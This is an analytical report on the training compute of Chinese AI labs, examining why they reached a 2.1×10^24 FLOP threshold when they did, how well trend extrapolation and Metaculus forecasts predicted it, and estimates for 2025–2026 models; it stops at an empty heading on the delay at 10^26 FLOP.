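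By 2023 even the start-ups had far more than $3 million. Zhipu raised 2.5 billion yuan that year from investors including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Caixin's *Alibaba and Tencent Join $340 Million Funding for AI Startup Zhipu* (2023). Zhitong Finance's *IPO News* (2025) gives Zhipu's spending on research and development (R&D). Fortune (2024) reported that Alibaba had led a $1 billion round in Moonshot AI, a year-old start-up. The table also uses MiniMax's listing document, SenseTime's annual results and the reported chip orders of the four largest buyers.

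| Company | Funds or spending | Amount | Share needed for a $2.9 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Raised in 2023 | $342 million | 0.9% |
| Zhipu | R&D spending in 2023 | About $73 million | 4% |
| MiniMax | Cloud computing for training in 2023 | $47 million | 6% |
| Moonshot | Funding round reported in March 2024 | $1 billion | 0.3% |
| SenseTime | Loss in 2023 | About $900 million | 0.3% |
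| Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba | Nvidia chips ordered for 2023 | $1 billion | 0.3% |

MiniMax earned $7.8 million in interest in 2023, more than twice the cost of the training run. SenseTime reported having 45,000 chips with a combined speed of 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which could have performed 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in about five days at 40% utilisation.

Start-ups had much less money in 2022. Zhipu spent 84 million yuan (about $12 million) on R&D that year, and the run would have taken a quarter of that. MiniMax spent $4.1 million on cloud computing for training, and the run would have taken about 70% of that. Lack of money could well have kept both companies below the threshold in 2022.

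No lab is known to have had the chips and a plan for a training run but shrunk the run to save money, which would be the clearest evidence that money was the main constraint. Reaching 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP soon after a funding round would be weaker evidence. Zhipu loosely fits that pattern, since Caixin reported its fundraising three months before GLM-4 came out. But Zhipu raised the money over the course of 2023 and spent six times as much on R&D that year as in 2022, so a lack of money probably delayed it by a few months at most.

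### Why research costs more than the final run

A lab may be able to afford the final training run but not the research that precedes it. Engineers test designs and data at smaller scales, use other models to generate training text, and train models that the company never releases.

Denain and Wu estimated how much this costs after MiniMax and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They took four quarters of spending on research compute from each company's documents. To estimate the cost of the final runs for models released about a quarter later, they converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to allow for uncertain prices and utilisation. Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024.

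At those shares, a lab whose final runs cost $2.9 million would spend between $13 million and $30 million on research compute in total. That is roughly 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, compared with the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues estimated. The two ranges are not directly comparable because Cottier and colleagues counted the FLOP needed to develop one model, while Denain and Wu counted a company's entire spending on research compute. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP.

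The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run costs. Without MiniMax's video models, the share of its training budget spent on final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. If the share was in that range in 2023, MiniMax had about $6 million to $11 million for final runs that year. That would have paid for two to four runs at $2.9 million each, but perhaps only one at the lower utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. MiniMax could therefore have afforded a run at the threshold in 2023, but it might have taken most of the year's budget for final runs.

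The same calculation gives another reason to doubt Epoch AI's full estimate for GLM-4. Even if Zhipu had spent its entire 2023 R&D budget on compute, 12.3% of it would have been about $9 million. At $2 per hour and 40% utilisation, that would buy 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold but only about half the estimate. Zhipu may have put a larger share into its flagship model in 2023 than it did later.

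Labs that follow others might need less research, since they can copy what already works. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 于 that a lab could replicate existing models cheaply, in a few attempts, using public papers and code, but that original research required many experiments and more computing power. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

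### When the labs decided to train large models

High-Flyer is the best evidence that the decision came late, because before 2023 it had the chips and money for a run of this size but no plan for one. It managed about 100 billion yuan, and 于 says it stockpiled its A100s in 2021, enough to reach the threshold in about 20 days. It only began hiring for a large-model team at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had become popular, and named its new company DeepSeek in May 2023. DeepSeek first crossed the threshold with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

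Liang gave a similar explanation for the rest of the industry. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that when ChatGPT came out, Chinese investors and large technology companies thought the gap was too wide and chose to work on applications. A year earlier, he had told 于 that big companies rarely train models without a business reason. He also said that some cloud providers built large training clusters only in 2022, when makers of self-driving cars wanted to rent them.

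Some companies already had language-model programmes before ChatGPT, so Liang's account is too simple for them. Baidu developed ERNIE 3.0 Titan in 2021 and launched its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023. Alibaba followed with its own chatbot in April. Zhipu, founded in 2019, released GLM-130B in 2022, and MiniMax lists its first language model, abab 1, under the same year. ChatGPT probably persuaded managers and investors to make these programmes much larger. MiniMax's cloud spending on training grew more than elevenfold from 2022 to 2023, and then threefold to $141 million in 2024.

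GLM-4 was released about thirteen and a half months after ChatGPT. Training a model with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP takes about two months on 1,000 H800s, so most of that time was available for preparation. Experience with GLM-130B may explain why Zhipu was ready before younger start-ups.

The late decision would look less important if a Chinese lab had planned a run of this size in 2021 or 2022 and given up because it lacked something else. If company budgets showed that managers first approved such runs in early 2023, and had not turned down earlier requests for lack of chips or cash, the decision would clearly have been the binding constraint.

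Building a team took part of the preparation time, but a shortage of experienced people doesn't seem to have been decisive. Liang said that the DeepSeek-V2 team was mostly recent graduates and doctoral students, and that nobody on it had returned from overseas. Later hiring is consistent with this. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that technical jobs at Chinese labs required 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 years at American ones. The Chinese average rose to 3.4 years when they counted only postings that gave a figure. The postings are from June 2026, so they are weak evidence about 2023, when far fewer people in China had trained a large model.

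### Text and engineering

A lab with less text can reach the same compute threshold by training a larger model. A dense model with 350 billion parameters reaches 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP after one trillion tokens, while a 72-billion-parameter model needs 4.9 trillion. But the larger model costs more to run and will usually be worse than a smaller one trained with the same compute on much more text. A lab that wants a useful model therefore has good reason to wait until it has enough text.

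Chinese labs quickly increased the amount of text they trained on, from 400 billion tokens for GLM-130B in 2022 to 7 trillion or more at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu by mid-2024. Good text was harder to find than raw text. Yang and colleagues report that Alibaba relaxed its quality filter to expand its dataset from 7 to 12 trillion tokens, but the extra text did not significantly improve performance, so the company trained its larger models on the 7-trillion-token dataset.

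A lack of suitable text may have kept Alibaba below the threshold in late 2023. Alibaba trained Qwen-72B, released that November, on about 3 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A tenth of the H800s it reportedly bought that year could have supplied the missing 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP in under ten days. Seven months later, Alibaba crossed the threshold by training a model of almost the same size on more than twice as much text. If it had only about 3 trillion tokens of adequate quality in the autumn of 2023, that would explain why it didn't continue the earlier run. It could also have stopped to meet a release date or because it was already planning a better model.

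Engineering problems lengthen the preparation and the training run. The developers of GLM-130B began their project in December 2021 but didn't start the successful run until 6 May 2022. In between, they dealt with hardware faults, unstable training and software that didn't work at this scale. The run then took 58 days on 768 A100s, which could have performed 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time at full speed. Training used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so overall utilisation was about 26%. At that rate, a run at the threshold would take about 300,000 A100 chip-days, compared with 195,000 at 40% utilisation.

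Hardware failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 2,100 chip-days. At the same rate, a run of 61,000 chip-days would have about 29, or one every two days if it lasted two months. If the lab lost three hours to each interruption, it would lose less than four days in total. An inexperienced team would probably lose more, particularly if training became unstable and it had to return to an earlier copy of the model. DeepSeek reported that it never had to do this with DeepSeek-V3, but by then it had already trained several large models.

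The several months of preparation for GLM-130B suggest that engineering delayed Chinese labs after they had decided to train large models but didn't stop them. If a lab had started a run of this size in 2022 or 2023 and abandoned it, engineering would look like the binding constraint. No such case is known, but labs rarely publicise these failures, so one may have happened.

### A lab may choose to use fewer FLOP

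Training DeepSeek-V2 took only about half the threshold compute, largely because the model uses less than a tenth of its parameters for each token. A dense model of the same total size, trained on the same text, would have needed more than five times the threshold.

DeepSeek also changed the attention step. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens and cuts memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount, according to ChinaTalk. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's price, and larger Chinese companies soon cut their own prices.

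DeepSeek-V2's design saved fewer chip-hours than its FLOP count suggests. DeepSeek reported in its paper that training took 172,800 H800 hours per trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.4 million hours for the whole run. At $2 per hour, that is $2.8 million, almost exactly the estimated cost of a run at the threshold. Utilisation was only about 20 to 25%, depending on whether attention is counted. A dense model trained with the same chip-hours at 40% utilisation would have come within 5% of the threshold.

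There is no sign that DeepSeek was trying to stay below any particular level of compute. Liang said that DeepSeek developed new designs to get stronger models from limited resources, while most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama. MiniMax reports that it adopted mixture-of-experts models early and significantly reduced the computing resources it needed. Such choices are partly a response to scarce chips, so a lab's preferences are hard to separate from its constraints. Showing that choice was decisive would require evidence that a lab had planned a larger run and had the resources for it, but preferred a smaller one.

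A lab that crosses late can therefore still have good models. DeepSeek-V2's test scores were typical of models trained with 4.6 times as much compute. A lab can also save compute by distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold but probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The evidence is thin, and the savings vary greatly from test to test.

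A lab can also cross the threshold early with a fairly weak model. Liang estimated in July 2024 that, for the same performance, the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the world's leading labs because their designs and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. If he was right, a Chinese model at the threshold would perform like a leading lab's model trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The fourfold gap is his own rough estimate, and DeepSeek's own models were probably closer to the frontier than that.

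### What DeepSeek's founder said limited him

Liang named different obstacles as DeepSeek grew. In May 2023 he told Yu that DeepSeek had computing power and engineers, but that venture capitalists were reluctant to fund research because they wanted to see products and sell their stakes quickly. High-Flyer's own research budget made up for this. In July 2024 he said that money had "never been the problem" and that the ban on advanced chips was. By then the United States had stopped Nvidia from selling H800s to China, and DeepSeek was working on larger models, so his complaint is better evidence about later runs than about the first crossing. In the same interview he said that Chinese innovation had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people.

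Companies without their own clusters had more reason to worry about chips in 2023. 于 called the shortage of fast chips at Chinese cloud providers the most direct limit on generative AI in the country, and cited a report that at most five Chinese companies had more than 10,000 such chips. The shortage could have delayed start-ups that had to rent chips, including Zhipu. It doesn't explain why the companies with more than 10,000 hadn't trained a model with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, since they had more than enough chips to do it.

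DeepSeek has since needed outside money as well. Fortune (2026) reports that it was raising funds partly to expand its computing capacity. Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newer Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting cited in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He was less concerned about the shortage of AI talent, which he called a passing phase that new industries usually overcome in two or three years, according to a translated transcript published by The Low Down.

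## Forecasting the date from past growth

Extrapolating in May 2023 from earlier training runs would have put the release of the first Chinese model trained with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP between January and August 2024. The median Metaculus forecast was 3 July 2024. Both forecasts are close to the release dates of GLM-4 (16 January 2024) and Qwen2-72B (7 June 2024). But the extrapolation only works if Chinese training runs start growing again after more than a year without growth, and one question is too little evidence to tell whether the Metaculus forecasters were skilled or lucky.

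### The calculation

The method assumes that the largest Chinese run grows by the same factor every year. The time until a run reaches the threshold is then:

years = log(threshold ÷ largest run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The best-documented starting point in May 2023 was GLM-130B, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and finished training in early July 2022. Huawei's PanGu-Σ, from March 2023, probably took more compute. Its reported chips and training time imply about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation.

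A forecaster could have estimated the growth rate by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4. Training compute rose about 67-fold in the 2.8 years between them, or 4.5 times a year. Later estimates are similar. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues used 4 times a year for the largest models, and Epoch AI now gives about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. A forecaster who expected export controls to slow Chinese labs might have chosen 3 times a year.

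The threshold is 6.7 times GLM-130B's training compute. At the faster growth rate of 4.5 times per year, reaching it would take log 6.7 ÷ log 4.5, or about 1.27 years, so the training run would end in October 2023.

The last step is to add the time between training and release. GLM-130B came out about a month after its training ended, while Falcon-180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, may have taken up to six months. The table uses an assumed gap of three months.

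| Starting point | Yearly growth | Time to threshold | Training reaches threshold | Model comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 4.5 times | 1.27 years | October 2023 | January 2024 |
| GLM-130B | 3 times | 1.74 years | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| PanGu-Σ | 4.5 times | 0.87 years | January 2024 | April 2024 |
| PanGu-Σ | 3 times | 1.19 years | May 2024 | August 2024 |

A question that uses the publication date, such as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), needs no further delay in principle, but somebody still has to notice the model and estimate its compute. Rahman and colleagues set up an automated news search meant to find any model within three months of its release.

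The four dates understate the uncertainty. If PanGu-Σ took only 4 × 10^23 FLOP, training compute grew threefold a year and the lab waited six months to release the model, it would come out in March 2025. Starting from GLM-130B, with the faster growth rate and a one-month delay, gives the earliest date, November 2023. The record for training compute also rises in jumps, so a sensible 80% range would be wider, perhaps September 2023 to summer 2025.

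If a Chinese lab trained a larger model that isn't publicly known, the true date would be earlier. For example, if a lab had secretly used twice the compute of the starting-point model at the same time that model was trained, the forecast date would be five and a half months earlier with 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, or seven and a half months earlier with threefold growth.

A bigger problem is that the compute used in Chinese training runs was hardly growing. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from December 2021, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP if it trained on as much text as GLM-130B. Extrapolating from that model puts the crossing in October 2022 at the faster growth rate and February 2023 at the slower one. Both dates had already passed when the question opened, and no known Chinese model had come close to the threshold. A forecaster who measured growth from ERNIE 3.0 Titan to PanGu-Σ would have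 found roughly no growth and predicted that no Chinese lab would ever cross. The dates in the table therefore assume that growth was about to resume. Past compute figures alone didn't support that assumption, though ChatGPT's success was a good reason to make it.

Instead of choosing a growth rate, a forecaster could have assumed a constant lag behind American labs. GLM-130B matched GPT-3's training compute about 26 months after GPT-3 came out. The first American model above 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP was probably Google's PaLM, from April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding 26 months gives June 2024, the month Qwen2-72B came out. If ERNIE 3.0 Titan was the first Chinese model to match GPT-3, the lag was only about 19 months and the forecast becomes early November 2023. The close match with Qwen2-72B is therefore partly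 luck.

### The Metaculus forecast

The combined forecast of fourteen people on Metaculus had a median of 3 July 2024. Half of the probability lay between 29 February and 5 November 2024, and 1.5% lay after 1 January 2026.

The next table compares this forecast with each defensible crossing date. The last column assumes a bell-shaped curve with the published quartiles.

| Date | Reason for choosing it | Days before the median | Probability on earlier dates |
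|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | ERNIE 4.0, if it crossed | 260 | About 8% |
| 16 January 2024 | GLM-4 | 169 | About 18% |
| 28 May 2024 | Recorded by Metaculus | 36 | About 42% |
| 7 June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | 26 | About 44% |

The forecast's median was later than all four dates, by less than six weeks for the last two and by five and a half months for GLM-4. GLM-4's release also falls outside the middle half of the forecast, but that isn't a serious failure, since the true date should fall outside the middle half of a well-calibrated forecast half the time.

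A forecaster with no knowledge could spread the probability evenly from the day the question opened to 1 January 2026. The Metaculus forecast put about 1.9 times as much probability on 28 May 2024 as that even spread, and about 1.3 times as much on GLM-4's date. This is weak evidence that the Metaculus forecasters knew something about the date, and almost no evidence if GLM-4 was the first model to cross the threshold.

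Past results on Metaculus suggest that accuracy improves only slowly beyond about ten forecasters, so the small number here matters less than having only one question with one outcome. Telling a good group from a lucky one would take many similar questions. Forecasters who can see the combined forecast also don't make fully independent guesses.

It is also unclear when the 14 people made their forecasts. A quarter of the probability was on dates before 29 February 2024. Many of the forecasts were probably months old when the question resolved in May, since people updating just before then would be unlikely to leave that much probability on past dates unless they thought a model already on the market qualified.

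The scores fit this explanation. The group's baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, was 1.0, barely better than the even spread. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, ordinary scores take into account how long each forecast stood, while a "spot" score uses the forecast at a single moment. The low baseline score so suggests that the group's earlier forecasts were worse than its final one. The group's peer score of 13.4 shows that the combined forecast still did better than the average participant.

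Larger groups were less confident on related questions. On the question by dschwarz and will_aldred about a frontier lab in China before 2026, 136 forecasters gave a probability of 83%. On another Metaculus question, open for five weeks in early 2024, 37 forecasters gave 81% to a frontier Chinese model before 2027. The 14 people on the FLOP question in effect gave a crossing before 2026 more than 98%. Some of this gap may exist because the larger groups allowed for a stricter definition of "frontier" than the FLOP threshold. The outcomes don't show which group was better calibrated, because all three questions resolved Yes or well before the deadline.

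### Falcon-180B and the question about non-democracies

For comparison, PeterWildeford's question on whether a non-democracy would have a frontier lab before 2026 opened on 2 May 2023. Forty-three forecasters gave it an 85% chance, and it resolved Yes four months later, on 6 September.

That was the day the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) announced Falcon-180B. The press release, TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), gives 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens:

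6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 1.8 times the threshold, and the reported hardware also suggests that the run passed it. According to The Decoder's *Falcon 180B open-source language model outperforms GPT-3.5 and Llama 2* (2023), training took about 7 million chip-hours. TII's model card, *falcon-180B*, lists the chips as up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. At full speed they could have performed 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the operation count implies a utilisation of 48%. That is near the top of the normal range, but even at 30% the run would have reached 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

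The resolver's own explanation is still missing, but the question almost certainly resolved because of Falcon-180B, the only known model from a non-democracy that fits the date. A user commenting on Manifold's *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important* offers indirect support, crediting the Emirates with the first frontier model from outside the United States and citing Metaculus. But the user doesn't name Falcon, and the cited question is about labs outside the United States rather than labs in non-democracies.

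If Falcon-180B did decide it, the two Metaculus questions narrow down what "frontier lab" meant. Falcon counted at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-72B, at 1.3 × 10^24, apparently didn't, since the question about China stayed open for six months after its release. If the definition was a fixed amount of compute and the resolver was paying attention, the cut-off lay between those two figures, a range that includes 2.1 × 10^24.

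Extrapolation would have predicted TII's date badly. Its previous large model, Falcon-40B, was trained on about one trillion tokens, using 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If training compute had grown by a factor of 4.5 a year from that model's release in May 2023, it would have reached the threshold in November 2024, fourteen months after TII announced a model well above it. TII increased its training compute about sixteenfold between the two models, which it could do quickly because it rented the chips instead of building a cluster. Few people seem to have been watching TII. Manifold's list of labs that might join the frontier with ten times more compute included Yandex, from Russia, but no lab from the Emirates.

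Extrapolating a trend is more reliable for a country with many large labs, because the national record for training compute doesn't depend on any one lab's plans. In 2023, China had at least half a dozen labs that might have set the record, compared with one in the Emirates.

Falcon-180B also shows how long a training run can go without public notice. TII began training in early 2023, before the question opened. With all 4,096 chips running, the run would have taken about 71 days and passed 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP after about 40. So TII may already have crossed the threshold when PeterWildeford asked whether a lab like it would exist by 2026. Over such a short period, information about which labs are training which models is more useful than a growth rate.

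### How fast Chinese training runs grew

Epoch AI later measured the growth directly, using its database as it stood on 7 January 2025. It compared models from organisations headquartered in China with models from everywhere else. In each group it kept only the models that were among the ten largest when they came out, which it calls the rolling top ten, then dropped models that don't process language and those from before 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

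Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute in each group, since growth by a constant factor is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It also tried a segmented regression, which lets the line change slope at one date, with or without an upward jump. It tested every month that had at least ten models on each side as a possible breakpoint. To choose between versions, Epoch used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. When two versions scored almost the same, it compared how well each predicted AI models left out of the fit, and chose the simpler version if those results were also close.

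The trend line chosen for China bends in October 2021, after which training compute grows 2.9-fold a year. The line for the rest of the world has no bend, and compute there grows 4.8-fold a year. China's bend came a year before the first US chip controls, so they can't have caused it.

The result depends on several choices:

| Method | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling top ten, preferred fit | 2.9 times a year | 4.8 times a year |
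| Rolling top ten, lowest BIC only | 3.5 times a year | 4.3 times a year |
| Largest model only | 3.1 times a year | 4.2 times a year |

In the second row, the Chinese line jumps upwards in April 2021 instead of bending in October. Chinese growth is slower in all three versions, but the size of the difference varies a lot. The gap widens by a factor of 1.7 each year with the preferred fit, but by a factor of only 1.2 with the fit that has the lowest BIC.

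Epoch measures the gap as the time Chinese labs would need to reach the level labs in other countries had in January 2025. This is about 2 years if Chinese training compute grows 2.9 times a year, or about 1.5 years with the alternative fit of 3.5 times a year. Two years of growth at 2.9 times a year multiplies compute by 8.4, so the trend for other countries was about eight times higher. The alternative fit gives a factor of 6.5.

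In January 2025, Chinese labs were where labs elsewhere had been about 16 months earlier, in the autumn of 2023. Compute elsewhere had since grown 8.4-fold. Because Chinese labs' compute grew more slowly, they needed two years to reach the level the others had in January 2025.

Metaculus forecasters expected a shorter delay. Fourteen people forecast how long after a Western developer a Chinese one would train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and their median was 11.6 months, with an interquartile range of 6.6 to 16.1 months. The question closed to forecasts five days before Epoch took its data. Epoch's figure of two years is closer to the actual delay at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-4 came out 21 months after PaLM, and Qwen2-72B 26 months after.

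### Weaknesses of the growth estimate

Undisclosed training runs affect the estimate of the gap more than the estimate of the growth rate. Epoch says its coverage may be worse for China than for other countries. If it missed large Chinese models throughout the period, the trend line for China would be too low, but its slope could still be right. If Chinese labs became more secretive over time, the slope would be too low as well.

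Epoch also estimated the compute of 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their test scores. It calls these estimates more speculative than most others in its data, but including them did not noticeably change the main results, so they are probably not a serious problem here.

The small sample is more worrying, because the data include only 49 Chinese models, divided between two segments, and several come from the same few companies. Epoch acknowledges that its minimum of ten models per segment is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to five reduces estimated growth outside China from 4.8 to 4.4 times a year. Epoch's data also don't clearly favour growth of 2.9 times a year over 3.5 for China, since the version with 3.5 had the better BIC.

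Starting from GLM-130B, growth of 2.9 times a year puts the crossing in April 2024, and growth of 3.5 times a year puts it in January 2024. The main objection to treating these impressive results as 2023 forecasts is hindsight, since Epoch fitted both rates to data that include the models that crossed. A fair test would use only what people knew on 30 May 2023. Epoch later counted only six Chinese models above 10^23 FLOP by that date, too few to measure a trend at that scale.

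The threefold rate in the first table has some of the same problem, because it is suspiciously close to what Epoch found later. The 4.5-fold rate doesn't have this problem because it comes only from GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the two forecasts that use it, January and April 2024, are the fairest test of the method. The January forecast is right for GLM-4, and the April forecast is about two months too early for Qwen2-72B.

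## Applying the method to larger runs

A Chinese lab had probably trained a model with 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and by 2026 several labs had trained models near GPT-4's scale, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. No Chinese run known by November 2026 is credibly above 10^26 FLOP, a level that an American lab passed in February 2025. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about half a year in broad comparisons of performance, but the lag in training compute is several times longer.

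### When the trend reaches each level

If the largest Chinese run grows 2.9-fold a year, it takes about 2.2 years (log 10 ÷ log 2.9) to grow tenfold. The dates depend heavily on the starting point. The table starts from Qwen2-72B, whose total training compute is documented, and from GLM-4, whose total is an Epoch AI estimate.

| Starting point | 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 scale | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
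| Qwen2-72B, 3.05 × 10^24 in June 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 | September 2027 |
| GLM-4, 1.2 × 10^25 in January 2024 | Already passed | July 2024 | January 2026 |

The GLM-4 row looks right at first, but not for later runs. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Doubao-pro, from May 2024 or later, and 3.6 × 10^25 for GLM-4-Plus, which Zhipu released in August 2024. At the same growth rate, GLM-4-Plus would have been followed by a run of 10^26 FLOP by August 2025, but more than a year after that date there is still no sign of one.

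Huawei's Pangu Ultra, from April 2025, fits the Qwen2-72B row instead. It is a dense model, and Huawei's commonly quoted figures are 135 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion tokens:

6 × (135 × 10^9) × (13.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

Pangu Ultra came out three months before the projected date for a 10^25 FLOP training run. It used less than a third of the compute estimated for GLM-4-Plus, although GLM-4-Plus came out eight months earlier.

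The mismatch probably comes mostly from the 2024 estimates. Epoch AI inferred the figure for GLM-4-Plus from test scores, and for the three Chinese models with known compute, the same method gave 1.1 to 4.6 times the true figure. Errors of that size would put GLM-4-Plus between 8 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. ByteDance never documented the inputs for Doubao-pro's estimate. If the true figures are near the low end, Chinese runs have grown fairly steadily since 2024. If the estimates are right, the largest Chinese run has hardly grown in two years, and the labs must have used their additional chips for other work.

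Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips, so a run of 10^25 FLOP is possible without Nvidia chips. At 30% utilisation, the run would have needed about 12,000 Ascend 910Bs for three months.

### The largest Chinese runs by late 2026

Chinese developers now publish the weights of many of their best models, which reveals the number of parameters, but fewer publish how much text they trained the models on.

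| Model and developer | Release | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus, Zhipu | August 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Doubao-pro, ByteDance | From May 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2.5 × 10^25 | Outside estimate |
| Pangu Ultra, Huawei | April 2025 | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | Quoted |
| Qwen3-Max, Alibaba | September 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 1.5 × 10^25 | Outside estimate, speculative |
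| GLM-4.6, Zhipu | September 2025 | Not needed here | Not needed here | 4.4 × 10^24 | Outside estimate |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot | January 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion in two stages | 5.9 × 10^24 | Developer's figures |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek | First half of 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Report |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | July 2026 | 104 billion | Undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^25 at 33 trillion tokens | Report, assumed tokens |
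| Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | July 2026 (preview) | About 90 billion, assumed | 36 trillion, assumed | 1.9 × 10^25 | Quoted size, assumed inputs |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best documented of the large models from 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both its active parameters and its training tokens, and the formula's result is 3% short of 10^25 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, including attention added about 13% to the formula's total. A similar addition would put V4-Pro at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but DeepSeek has since greatly reduced the compute that attention needs, so it is unclear whether V4-Pro reached 10^25. The smaller V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens. It took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also above the 2.1 × 10^24 threshold.

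Kimi K3 is probably larger. Moonshot's previous model, K2, had about 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), which makes 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, a summary of Moonshot's technical report, gives 104.2 billion active parameters for K3. But Moonshot disclosed no token total, chip count or chip-hours, as the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out. With as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the total would be:

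6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 2.06 × 10^25 FLOP

K3 would have reached 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, about as many as K2 trained on, and GPT-4's training compute after 34 trillion. Reaching 10^26 would have taken 160 trillion, nearly five times DeepSeek's total. A run that large also seems unlikely given the hardware Moonshot probably has. 华尔街见闻 guesses that it has several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation. At 40% utilisation, 6,700 H800s could have performed 2.06 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, while 8,000 would have needed a year for 10^26.

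Moonshot's other recent models continue the training of earlier ones, so their training compute is easy to miscount. Moonshot made K2.5 by training the K2 base model on another 15 trillion tokens, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so K2.5's training compute is the sum of both stages. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appears in *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese test of financial knowledge, has the same 2.8 trillion total parameters as K3 and differs only in its post-training, so it isn't a new run of K3's size.

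The figures for Alibaba's flagships are much less certain. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Qwen3-Max speculative. Alibaba's preview of Qwen3.8-Max gave its total size as 2.4 trillion parameters. The estimate in the table assumes that the model activates the same share of its parameters as K3, and that Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number implied by Epoch's figure for an earlier Qwen3 model. Either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

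The formula can't show whether very large models from several other labs reached 10^25 FLOP. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about a trillion parameters. If it has as many active parameters as Kimi K2, it would need 51 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion total parameters for LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, and says that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion. Zhipu's GLM-5, from early 2026, used about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP if the commonly quoted figures of 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens are right.

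ByteDance is the most important gap in these estimates. It has reportedly bought more chips than almost any other Chinese company, but it publishes too little about its Doubao models to estimate their training compute by counting operations. If an unannounced Chinese run used much more compute than K3, ByteDance is the most likely developer.

Which model first passed 10^25 FLOP therefore depends on the standard of proof, as it did for the 2023 threshold. Outside estimates suggest it was GLM-4, in January 2024. If the inputs must be published, the first would be Pangu Ultra, but it exceeds 10^25 by only 7%, less than the 20% margin that an operation count should have. K3 will almost certainly clear that margin if Moonshot publishes its token count.

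### The delay at 10^26

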